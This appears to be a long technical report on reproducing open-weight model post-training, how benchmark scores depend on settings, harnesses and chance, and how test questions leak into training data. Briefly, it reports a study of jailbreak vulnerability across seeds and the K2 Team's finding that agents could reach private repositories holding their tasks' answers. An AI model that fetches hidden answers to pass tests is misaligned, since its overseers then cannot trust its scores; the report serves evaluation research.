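Other groups worked on fine-tuning, where R1's public weights helped a great deal. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project collected 350,000 checked solutions from R1 and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The model scored 52.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3 for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. On an easier mathematics test, it scored 89.0 and DeepSeek's model scored 93.5.

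The OpenThoughts project switched to QwQ-32B as the teacher for OpenThinker3. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of OpenThinker3 and DeepSeek's distilled model under one setup. OpenThinker3 scored higher on AIME 2024, with 67.7 to 54.9, but DeepSeek's model scored higher on safety tests, with 54.0 to 31.6. A rebuilt model can match the original on the tests its makers tracked and still behave quite differently on others.

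No team appears to have publicly repeated the full post-training run on DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter base model. DeepSeek did supply many of the settings missing from its original report when *Nature* published an expanded version eight months later.

Reports on newer models have similar gaps. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) identifies 13 reinforcement learning methods that several public training programs include. Together, the technical reports of 13 large open-weight models mention only eight of these methods. Some reports describe variants under other names, so the actual number may be higher.

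A method's name doesn't specify its settings. The program TRL, for example, turns the KL penalty off by default and turns on a correction for mismatched probabilities when it uses a particular text generator. Two teams that both report "GRPO" with default settings may therefore have run different calculations. Publishing the configuration file and the exact code version removes most of this doubt.

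### Repeating a recipe that is already public

Even Ai2's releases leave small gaps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) post-trained models with a fixed version of Ai2's code and compared its settings with Ai2's public training log. The log showed that Ai2 had summed the loss across tokens, whereas the paper's run averaged it. This difference can change how much weight long answers receive. The paper could not have matched Ai2's run exactly, because that run started from a checkpoint Ai2 had not released.

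Dataset names can mislead too, because one name can cover different versions. Ai2's fine-tuning mixture for OLMo 2 has 939,344 prompts in the version for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The version for the 1-billion-parameter model has 866,138 rows.

Outsiders often change a recipe to suit their budget. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated DPO for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, with the same β and learning rate as Ai2. It used batches of 32 pairs on eight GPUs, whereas Ai2 used batches of 128. On the same 260,000 pairs, that means about 8,100 weight updates instead of about 2,000. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed Olmo 3's fine-tuning and DPO but left out reinforcement learning. Both changes are reasonable for those studies, but neither study repeats Ai2's post-training exactly.

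Training runs that differ only in their random seed, which affects things such as the order of the examples, can produce models that behave differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained using Ai2's published OLMo 2 commands with several seeds were vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The retrained models also unavoidably learned from answers that a slightly different model had written, because Ai2 had built its preference pairs using answers from its own fine-tuned model.

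Reinforcement learning adds more randomness. The model samples its answers at random, and in Ai2's system the weights can change while an answer is still being written. The order in which answers reach the trainer depends on the speed of the machines. Fixing the random seed also can't reproduce Ai2's choices between checkpoints, because they relied partly on "vibe tests", in which staff read the answers to a set of questions.

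Test scores also varied when Ettinger and colleagues tested the same models three times. The typical standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, 0.54 on AIME 2024 and 0.22 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, so the half-point GPQA gain during the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning could easily be noise. Scores would presumably vary more if the training were repeated too.

A repeated run is better judged by whether it reaches similar scores and behaviour, since requiring an exact copy is too strict. Ai2 has some evidence that this is achievable. It reran reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter Think model on faster software and reached similar performance in six days instead of 15. However, Ai2 was repeating its own work with its own staff, which is the easiest case.

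### What counts as open source

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data that a skilled person could "build a substantially equivalent system". The developer doesn't have to release the data itself, but must explain where all of it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered, and must list where others can download or buy whatever is available.

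None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla checked in August 2026 included this data recipe. The ten points printed next to that result come from OSI's older definition for software, which doesn't cover training data. The count covers only the releases Mozilla selected, so others may meet the standard. Mozilla's introduction praises the fully open Swiss national model.

Critics, including the Free Software Foundation, argue that the definition is too weak because people can't properly study or change a model without its training data. OSI's main defence is that some data, such as medical records, can't legally be shared, and that a stricter rule would exclude any model trained on such data.

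K2-Horizon's developers published the programs that made its post-training data and left others to regenerate the data. For the final round of fine-tuning, those programs relied mainly on two teacher models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Both have public weights, so they will remain available, but rerunning the programs will produce different answers. The K2 Team also used tasks from outside vendors and records of 54,073 internal coding sessions, which no program can recreate.

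The largest K2-Horizon model scored 37.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 before post-training, 46.1 after reinforcement learning and 70.2 after the final round, fine-tuning. About three quarters of the gain came in that final round, and others would have to remake the data it used. An independent team could test how much this matters by running the programs and comparing the results.

For post-training, the critics have the better case. The Olmo 3 and DAPO experiments show that the choice of answers or problems can change scores by many points, and a description of the data may omit the detail that mattered. Post-training files are also much easier to share than a pre-training corpus. Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning data is about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Ai2 used for pre-training. Developers can have good reason to withhold private conversations and licensed material, but that doesn't explain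 why they would withhold mathematics problems.

### Costs and limits

Ai2 puts the cost of the original 32-billion-parameter Think model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour. Post-training took only nine of those days, including time spent searching for good settings. A team that starts from the released base model and copies the settings can skip the pre-training and the search. It would still need a lot of computing power. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 took 21 days on 224 chips, or about $226,000 at the same price. Small university groups can more easily afford to repeat the 7-billion-parameter recipes, but some still stop before reinforcement learning.

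A developer spends much more than the cost of one successful run. In *Open by design* (2026), Ai2 reports that the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded it $152 million for open AI infrastructure. Few organisations that release their data have funding on that scale.

Publishing data also helps rights holders find their work in it. Ai2 removed examples with non-commercial or unclear licences and dropped one set of shared chatbot conversations because its origin was doubtful. Even so, some fine-tuning answers for Olmo 3 Instruct came from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A company that reuses that dataset would need to check whether OpenAI's terms restrict its plans.

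Full disclosure can also expose embarrassing mistakes. The K2 Team reports that an access token in its training sandboxes initially gave access to the team's private code repositories, where agents could find the answers to their tasks. A company selling a model might prefer to leave this out, but anyone trying to explain a failed attempt to repeat the training would want to know about it.

Fully open models still trail the best open-weight ones. The largest K2-Horizon model scores lower than GLM-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (70.2 to 77.9) and on the research-level physics problems of CritPt (8.6 to 20.9), though it scores higher on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of office-style work with software tools (65.3 to 59.9). The gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is wider between mid-sized models. K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.6, while Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.8.

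Openness probably isn't the main cause of fully open models' weak scores. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen3, and the K2 Team gave its 32-billion-parameter model no reinforcement learning. Still, weak scores limit how many people will use a recipe. An Olmo developer argues in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that fully open models have to compete on performance and can't survive as copies of what others released six to twelve months earlier.

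## How are release benchmark scores produced, and can two releases be compared?

To produce a benchmark score, the tester chooses the prompt wording, how much reasoning the model may write, which tools it can use, how many attempts it makes and how the answers are marked. Two developers can make different but reasonable choices and get different scores from the same weights. Readers can compare two releases if the test version and main settings match and the gap in scores is larger than chance alone would produce. Among the main open-weight releases of 2026, the test versions or main settings often differ, and many of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

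### DeepSeek-V4, from question to score

DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-V4* how it prompted its post-trained models during testing. For most maths problems, it asked the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, where a program could find it. It gave V4-Pro in Max mode a different prompt, which asked for a rigorous proof that the answer was right. DeepSeek mentions this prompt only for V4-Pro, so V4-Flash in the same mode apparently got the ordinary one. DeepSeek doesn't specify the prompt it gave to rival models.

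The next choice is the temperature. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly. DeepSeek used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, for knowledge and reasoning tasks. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Some developers also exclude unlikely tokens. *K2-Horizon* reports that the K2 Team tested its models with a "top-p" of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. At any temperature above zero, a model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next.

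The thinking budget has a much larger effect, as V4-Pro's scores in its three modes show:

| Test | Non-think (8,000 tokens) | High (128,000) | Max (384,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition maths) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| Apex (very hard maths) | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |

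V4-Pro's HMMT score can be 31.7 or 95.2 depending on the mode, so a score quoted without the mode is ambiguous. V4-Pro scored 10.9 points higher on Apex in Max mode than in High mode, but this gain can't be attributed to the token limit alone, because the modes also differ in training and prompting.

Agent tasks need a harness as well. For coding, DeepSeek used its own harness, which had only a command line and a file editor. The model could take up to 500 steps and use 512,000 tokens of context. For web search, DeepSeek used another in-house harness, which had a search tool and Python, with the same limits. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts on the web, it also used a "discard-all" strategy, which clears earlier tool results from the context so that the model can keep searching.

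Marking answers is simple when a program can compare them with a reference or run a set of tests. DeepSeek's score on Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates its contestants, takes more work to produce. DeepSeek collected 114 problems from 14 contests held between May and November 2025 and had the model write 32 solutions to each problem. It then simulated a contestant by drawing ten of the 32 at random and submitting them one after another. If the first two failed and the third passed, for example, the model received the median score of the people who had also solved that problem after two failures. The model's total score in each contest determined its rank, which was then converted to a rating. DeepSeek averaged the ratings over all possible draws and then over the contests.

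V4-Pro's Codeforces rating was 3206, compared with 3168 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. DeepSeek calls this an internal benchmark, and its ratings aren't comparable with another laboratory's because different contests, a different submission limit or easier tests would change them.

The last step is to fill in the rivals' scores. DeepSeek left some entries blank for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their APIs, the online services that run the models for customers, were too busy to respond. It also skipped GPT-5.4 on the tests of million-token inputs because that API failed on many of the queries. Leaving a blank is better than guessing, but Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 are open-weight models, so DeepSeek could have downloaded them and run the tests on its own machines. That would have taken time and chips. Because of the gaps, V4-Pro is shown ahead of only two rivals on Codeforces.

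### How much of a score is chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that its makers could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A benchmark score's standard error is roughly how far the score typically falls from the one the model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. At 80% correct, the standard error is about 7.3 points on 30 questions, the size of a full year of the AIME, and 1.8 points on 500. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, or 66% to 94% for 30 questions and 76% to 84% for 500.

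SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, fits the second case almost exactly. In DeepSeek's table, four models score between 80.2 and 80.8 percent, a difference of three repairs, which is too small to rank them.

DeepSeek sometimes draws conclusions that its results don't support. It writes that V4-Pro marginally outperforms Kimi and GLM models on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. But in its own table, Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with 90.5 to V4-Pro's 90.1. One question is worth about half a point, so neither model has a meaningful lead.

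Internal tests are often even smaller. DeepSeek had people do a blind comparison of V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 office tasks in Chinese. V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the time. If each task gave one verdict, the standard error is 8.8 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 80%. Counting ties as successes also makes V4-Pro look better, because two equally good models would each win or tie more than 50% of the time.

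Repeating a test removes only some of the uncertainty in its score. Suppose a model scores 80% on 30 questions. If it has an 80% chance on every question, averaging four runs halves the standard error to about 3.7 points. If it always solves 24 of them and never solves the other six, every run gives the same score and the standard error stays at 7.3 points. Real tests fall between these two cases. DeepSeek's 32 solutions per Codeforces problem average out most of the randomness in the model's answers, but the test still covers only 14 contests. DeepSeek doesn't report how much the rating varied between contests. If the standard deviation were 200 points, which is a guess, the standard error of the average would be about 53 points, larger than V4-Pro's 38-point lead over GPT-5.4.

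Comparisons are more precise when both models answer the same questions and the tester publishes the result for each question. Suppose two models score 82% and 80% on 500 questions. If a reader knows only the totals and treats them as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points. If the per-question results show that the models differed on only 40 questions, with the first model right on 25 and the second on 15, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points. The two-point lead still isn't conclusive, but the evidence for it is much stronger. Release tables give only the totals, so readers are normally left with the larger standard error.

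### One try, several tries and every try

A "pass@1" score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Testers often estimate it by averaging several runs, as the K2 Team did with three runs of Toolathlon-Verified and four answers to each LiveCodeBench problem. Pass@k instead counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is right. In a majority vote, the model answers several times and the tester grades only the most common answer. Pass^k, the strictest of these measures, requires all k attempts to be right.

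The table shows the score each measure would give for one question with five independent attempts. It assumes that every wrong answer is the same, which makes it hardest for the correct answer to win the vote.

| Chance of success on one try | At least one right | Majority right | All five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 32% | 1% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 8% |
| 90% | Nearly 100% | 99% | 59% |

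Best-of-several scores suit tasks where the user can tell which attempt is right. DeepSeek reports pass@8 on 200 university-level competition problems that require formal proofs. This is reasonable because a proof checker rejects every faulty proof, so a user with eight attempts would know which one to keep. Moonshot's pass@5 score of 23.0 for Kimi K3 on ZeroBench, a set of hard questions about images, follows that benchmark's official rules. But a user with five different answers to a question about a photograph has no checker and would often choose the wrong one.

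Models with excellent single-try scores can still be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and they got at least one of four attempts right for every family. When all four attempts had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

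Much of that fall is what arithmetic predicts, since four independent attempts at 97% each would all succeed 88.5% of the time. So the result suggests that the best models' mistakes are scattered across many families instead of concentrated in a few that they can never solve. Scattered mistakes are awkward for a company that wants to automate a process with many steps, because it can't just avoid the bad cases.

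The numbers probably overstate how often these models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues at Google kept only original prompts that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. The gap between single-try and consistent performance is more useful than either score. Weaker models had far larger gaps, up to 80.1 points, but release tables mostly report averages, which don't show this.

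### What the harness adds

Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, kept models' weights fixed and changed the software around them, called the harness. In the test, DeepPlanning, an agent plans a trip of several days, including flights and hotels, within a limited number of steps. A model read the records of earlier runs and proposed changes to the harness, such as new tools or a file of lessons learned, and the researchers kept those that helped. They tuned the harness on 48 tasks and used another 72 only for the final measurements.

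Kimi K3's score on those 72 tasks rose about 12%, from 0.402 with a bare harness to 0.451 with an improved one, even though the model didn't change. The average number of steps fell from 23.3 to 10.1. Kimi K3 had an unusual advantage because it had proposed the harness changes itself, though for smaller models. Each score is the average of four runs, but the results of the individual runs aren't available, so nobody can calculate how much of the 0.049 gain is noise.

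Tian and colleagues measured the smaller models more carefully. With an improved harness, Qwen3.5-4B went from 0.16 to 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B from 0.32 to 0.44 on the same 72 tasks. Single runs of one set-up typically varied by 0.023, and sometimes by much more. Four runs of Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.171, 0.096, 0.176 and 0.190. The team therefore treated a difference as real only if it exceeded 0.07 between two single runs, or 0.035 between two four-run averages. Kimi K3's gain would pass the 0.035 threshold if its scores were similarly noisy. However, scores from the same set-up could also drift by up to 0.05 from one night to another.

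Some harness effects come from small choices. On a web-browsing test, Tian and colleagues traced most of a model's improvement during development to one edit, which kept the last two web pages in the model's context instead of one. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that when a harness summarized long conversations for Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6, the summary sometimes came too late to leave room for another turn, and the testers had to change the setting. If no one had read the records of the runs, those failures would have looked like failures of the models.

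Testers disagree about which harness is fair. Using the same harness for every model makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the weights. But developers train models to work with particular software, so a generic harness can put a model at a disadvantage. Moonshot AI warns that Kimi K3's output may become "highly unstable" if the harness doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning to it. Running each model in its developer's harness avoids this problem, but it means comparing whole products. *Frontier3DBench* (2026), a test of 3D design, takes that approach. Kimi models run in Kimi's own software, but MiniMax's and Alibaba's models run in Anthropic's Claude Code because their developers have no harness of their own. *Benchmarks as Software* offers a better solution by running both a common harness and, where one exists, the developer's preferred harness.

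Choosing the best of several results adds another bias. In three rounds of their experiment, Tian and colleagues selected harnesses that had scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323. When they measured the same harnesses again, the scores fell to 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305, so part of each winning score had been luck. A developer that tries four harnesses and publishes the highest score inflates its result in the same way, and readers can't correct for this unless they know how many harnesses it tried.

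The scoring software can shift scores too. DeepPlanning uses a language model to convert each written plan into a structured form, which a program then scores. Agents sometimes submitted several drafts in one answer, and the converter picked one without flagging it. In a sample of such answers, Tian and colleagues found this inflated scores by about 0.025 on average, half of Kimi K3's gain from the better harness.

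### Terminal-Bench in four releases

Terminal-Bench appears in most open-weight releases of agent models, so it is suitable for trying a comparison. The three developers other than GLM's each included a GLM model as a rival, and the last column gives its score from each developer's table.

| Release | Score | Version | Harness | Stated budget | GLM score and its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
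| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.9 | 2.0 | DeepSeek's own | 500 steps, 512,000 tokens of context | GLM-5.1: 63.5, source not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | 81.0 | 2.1 | Terminus-2 | Time limit, lifted for a second run in Claude Code | Z.ai's own results: 81.0, and 82.7 in Claude Code |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3 | 2.1 | KimiCode | Maximum reasoning effort | GLM-5.2: 82.7, copied from Z.ai |
| K2-Horizon (largest) | 70.2 | 2.1 | Artificial Analysis's standard set-up | High reasoning effort | GLM-5.2: 77.9, same set-up as K2-Horizon |

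GLM-5.2 has scores of 77.9, 81.0 and 82.7 on the same version of the same test. The lowest two may come from the same harness, because Moonshot's footnotes indicate that Artificial Analysis also uses Terminus-2. Naming the harness is therefore not enough to make scores comparable, since time limits, software versions and hosting services can also differ.

Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. If version 2.1 kept them all, each task is worth 1.1 points, and the standard error of a difference between two models, calculated from total scores alone, is around five to seven points. The largest K2-Horizon model scores 7.7 points below GLM-5.2 in the table's fairest comparison, which used the same set-up for both. GLM-5.2 is probably better at these tasks, but this result alone isn't conclusive. Kimi K3's 5.6-point lead over GLM-5.2 is weaker evidence because the gap is smaller and the harnesses differ.

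Kimi K3 scored 18 points higher than K2-Horizon. GLM-5.2's lowest and highest scores differed by five points because of the harness. Even if Kimi K3 gained as much from its harness, a lead of about 13 points would remain, so a reader can reasonably conclude that it is the stronger model on this test.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score shouldn't be ranked with the others. DeepSeek knew that Z.ai had reported faults in the test environments of version 2.0, but kept the original tasks to keep its score consistent with earlier ones. On a verified subset of the tasks, V4-Pro scored about 72. So correcting or removing faulty tasks can move a score by four points with no change to the model.

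For each closed rival, Moonshot used the best published score across harnesses, from Artificial Analysis or OpenAI, which was fairly generous. Türkoğlu found in a count of technical reports that copying scores is common. It saves a great deal of money, but it means that one row of Moonshot's table mixes four harnesses and at least four testers.

### Changing the benchmarks

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a score of 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In its October launch post for Kimi K3.1 Pro, it reported a score of 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. K3.1 Pro is the better model, but its score is lower because the newer test is harder. Moonshot also changed its internal coding test. Kimi K3 scored 72.9 on Kimi Code Bench 2.0, and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 on version 3.0, which has long tasks. For this test, Moonshot also ran Kimi K3 on the new version, where it scored 55.95, so readers can see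 an improvement of about five points.

Developers have a good reason to replace old tests. In Moonshot's July table, all six models scored between 82.7 and 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and between 91.0 and 94.1 on GPQA Diamond. Tests can hardly separate the best models when all of them already answer most questions correctly. But the developer also chooses the new tests, and it usually knows its own results before it publishes the table. A model that is strong at coding and weak at recalling facts looks better in a table with eight coding tests.

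This makes it hard to compare developers across even a short period. DeepSeek's main table for V4-Pro has 22 benchmarks. Only five appear in recognisably the same form in Moonshot's table for Kimi K3: GPQA Diamond, BrowseComp, MCP Atlas, and Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools. Three more appear in different versions. The two tables also have no models in common (DeepSeek compares V4-Pro with GPT-5.4, for example, and Moonshot compares K3 with GPT-5.6 Sol), so readers can't use a shared model to check whether the two set-ups give similar scores.

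MCP Atlas, a test of how well agents use tools, shows why that check would help. V4-Pro scored 73.6 and Kimi K3 scored 84.2, a gap that is unlikely to be chance on several hundred tasks. Every model in DeepSeek's table scored between 66.6 and 73.8, and every model in Moonshot's scored between 82.6 and 84.7. Newer models may account for the whole difference, but the jump is suspiciously even, and a more lenient judge could have raised every score in Moonshot's table. Moonshot reports in footnotes that it set a limit of 100 turns and used Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, while DeepSeek mentions neither for its own run.

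BrowseComp scores are a little easier to compare. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 scored 91.2 when its context was condensed each time it reached 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 without context management. V4-Pro scored 83.4 with DeepSeek's discard-all method of managing context. Context management evidently made little difference to Kimi K3's score, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the models, though their search tools may also have differed.

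Fallback models further complicate comparisons with closed models. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reproduces part of the release table for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its columns for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are all marked "with fallback", meaning that another model may take over when the first one declines a request. Fable 5.1 scored 57.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, below Opus 5.5 at 66.4, but part of Fable's score may come from its fallback model.

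Indexes that combine several benchmarks also change their contents between versions. The K2 Team used version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which includes GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 4.3.2, which drops GPQA Diamond and uses Terminal-Bench 4.0. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 55 on version 4.3.2, which is not equivalent to a 55 on an earlier version. Neither score is comparable to the model's 337 points on the same firm's Progress Index.

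### Missing settings and proposed remedies

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these problems across the whole field, gathering about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They checked whether a minimal set of settings was reported for each combination of model, benchmark and metric: the temperature and the maximum output length, and for agents also the harness, the plan for the test and its limits. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. For agent benchmarks, the plan and the limits were always missing.

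Outsiders rarely provide a second measurement. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, all the results came from one party. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model. The scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these groups (51.9%).

That last figure doesn't show that half of all scores are wrong. The 5% threshold is the same whatever the size of the test. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, two runs with identical settings will differ by more than five points about 63% of the time. With 500 questions, this happens about 4% of the time. The 181 groups are also a tiny and probably unusual part of the collection, since organisations tend to repeat tests of famous models or doubtful results. The paper gives a much lower rate of disagreement, 7.2%, among all the pairs with more than one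 reporting party.

Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 pairs. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, compared with 0.0% for the developers' entries.

The release documents don't fit that average of zero very well. DeepSeek gives the temperature and context limit for each mode. Moonshot gives the temperature, top-p and reasoning effort for Kimi K3, and the K2 Team gives similar settings for K2-Horizon. If the basic settings are temperature and output length, the 180 pairs have 360 fields. A single filled field would have raised the average to 0.3%, so the collection must not have included a temperature from any developer.

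The way the collection grew probably explains part of this. Much of it came from converters that read the log files of standard testing software, which record settings automatically. Other results came from leaderboards and volunteers. A developer's score was probably entered as a number from a table, without the paragraph on settings several pages earlier. The 180 pairs may also include many older models whose developers left the settings out. Reading the original documents for those pairs would show whether they did, and might take a few days. Until then, the zero is better evidence that software has trouble collecting developers' settings than that developers never state them.

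Reuel and colleagues took their results from Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public repository launched in February 2026. Each entry can hold the score, the settings, the prompt template and the tester's relationship to the developer. It can also hold the model's result on each question, which would allow more precise paired comparisons that can't be made from release tables. Evaluation Cards presents this data in one view for researchers and another in plain language for officials, with warnings when settings are missing or scores disagree. The main obstacle is that developers have to supply the data, and a company whose lead depends on a favourable harness has little reason to do so.

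*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a separate proposal with a similar name that requires less information. Each model gets a short summary that lists the languages and types of input tested, along with the metric, score and prompt style for every benchmark. The summary also has sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments. When the team filled in a trial card for a small Qwen3 model, they could not find the metric for six of the 11 capability benchmarks.

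The card in the trial also appears to name the wrong model. It lists Qwen3-4B-Base, but an 81.2% score for following instructions would be remarkable for a base model, and the scores appear to belong to the post-trained version with reasoning switched off. The format also has no dedicated fields for temperature, token budget, harness or number of runs, so a developer could complete every field and still leave out most of what separates GLM-5.2's three Terminal-Bench scores.

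*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, has a simple table that would fill much of this gap. It lists each agent's harness, exact harness version, reasoning effort and output limit. Kimi K3, for example, ran in Kimi Code 0.31.0 at high effort, with up to 131,072 tokens of output. The testers took most of these values from the requests the harness actually sent, and left a cell empty when they could not confirm a value. They also found that some harnesses change the settings during a run. Meta's Muse Code makes extra calls at low or medium effort to monitor the main agent, so "maximum effort" alone would not have described the run correctly.

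## Had the model already seen the test questions?

A benchmark score should predict how well a model handles questions it hasn't seen. If the test questions were in its training data, the model may have memorized the answers, and the score will be misleading even if the tester is careful and the harness is fair. This problem, known as train-test overlap or contamination, includes close copies of test questions as well as exact ones. Some developers of open-weight models describe how they search for it, but the best evidence of its extent comes from outsiders' experiments.

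### How test questions enter training

A developer can collect test questions unintentionally in several ways, according to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). Benchmark makers post their questions on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where web crawlers find them. Some benchmarks reuse text that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. A company that sells access to a model may also store the questions that testers send to it and train a later model on them.

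People publish solutions too, and a model learns more from a page with both a problem and its worked answer than from the problem alone. A teacher model generating synthetic data may reproduce a test question it memorized but change the names, leaving no exact copy for the developer to find. In post-training, developers also write or buy tasks that resemble a benchmark because they want the model to do that kind of work.

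*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two of these practices, "benchleaking" and "benchmaxxing". In benchleaking, the test's own questions enter the training data. In benchmaxxing, the developer trains on similar questions rather than the test's own, tunes the model to the answer format, or guesses what the grader rewards. Few people would defend deliberate benchleaking, but training on similar tasks is harder to judge because it may also make the model more useful.

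Developers differ on what counts as overlap between training data and test questions. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) removed a training prompt only if it matched a test prompt exactly, or shared both wording and a specific detail, such as a quoted title. It removed 27 of 12,999 prompts and kept those that only asked for the same type of writing as a test prompt. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) checked for training tasks from the same code repositories as SWE-bench Verified, because a model trained on a codebase may repair it more easily. Its main set of 7,500 tasks contained one such task, from the Flask web framework, but it was not the benchmark's Flask task.

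*IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a model for industrial purchasing whose developers removed exact copies of their main benchmark's questions from the training data. But they had used the model's mistakes on that benchmark to decide what training data to make next, so they call it a development diagnostic and not a blind test. This is a good standard, and many scores in release tables would probably not count as blind tests under it, because developers watch benchmarks while they train.

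### Matching word sequences

The usual check looks for sequences of words, called n-grams, that appear in both the training data and the test. Suppose a test includes the question "A baker sells 24 rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many rolls does she sell that day?" It has 23 words, so it contains 16 overlapping sequences of eight words. A training page with a copy of the question in a list of exercises contains all 16, so the check finds it.

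Another page has this version: "In the morning a baker sold 24 rolls. Sales fell by half in the afternoon. Find the day's total." The problem and the answer, 36, are the same, but the two versions never share more than three words in a row, so the check finds nothing. It would also miss a translation of the problem.

Matching can also flag harmless text. Zhang and colleagues point to a 14-word stock phrase in questions from the LSAT, the American law school test, which a document can contain without containing any of the questions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the documentation of the Swiss national model, reports that the developers removed 60,367 of 346,751 examples (17.41%) from one multilingual dataset and that most were false positives. The check removed less than 2% of each of the other fine-tuning datasets listed.

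The results depend heavily on the length of the sequence and the number of matches required. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) flagged any document that shared a single 13-gram with a test question. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, took about 20 eight-word phrases from each test question and dropped a training example only if it contained at least half of them.

Rufus-Air also shows how much word matching can miss. An n-gram search found 26 overlapping pairs of training examples and test questions. The developers then compared texts by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and confirmed another 42 pairs after reviewing the closest matches by hand. Word matching had missed more than half of the 68 pairs, even though most involved AIME 2024 problems copied exactly or with light changes in format.

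A language model can also judge the candidates. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) tested eight cleaning methods on 16 open datasets for reinforcement learning in mathematics, with about 1.7 million problems in total. The best-documented method used a model as judge. On datasets held out for the final test, 98.1% of the matches it accepted were real, and it found 98.2% of the real matches among the candidate pairs. The second figure excludes copies that the initial search missed, so the share of all real matches found could be lower.

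### What current releases report

In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia describes one of the broader checks. It covers both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, and combines 8-grams and 13-grams with embeddings and a judge model. The table compares other recent releases, including the Arabic-centred model in *Jais 3* (2026) and the command-line agents in *Tmax* (2026).

| Release | Data checked | Method | Benchmarks and results |
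|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | Pre-training | Shared sequences of 8 tokens | Scanned for 208 benchmarks; matches removed for the 18 with reported scores |
| Jais 3 | Continued pre-training, its final "cooldown" phase and fine-tuning | N-gram overlap, after merging Arabic spelling variants | 210,269 test questions for the cooldown data; 1,952 lines removed |
| Apertus 1.5 | Fine-tuning | Matching against its evaluation benchmarks | Removals listed for each dataset, from 0% to 17.41% |
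| Rufus-Air | Fine-tuning | Half of about 20 eight-word phrases | The benchmarks it reports; 68 overlapping pairs confirmed, with help from embeddings |
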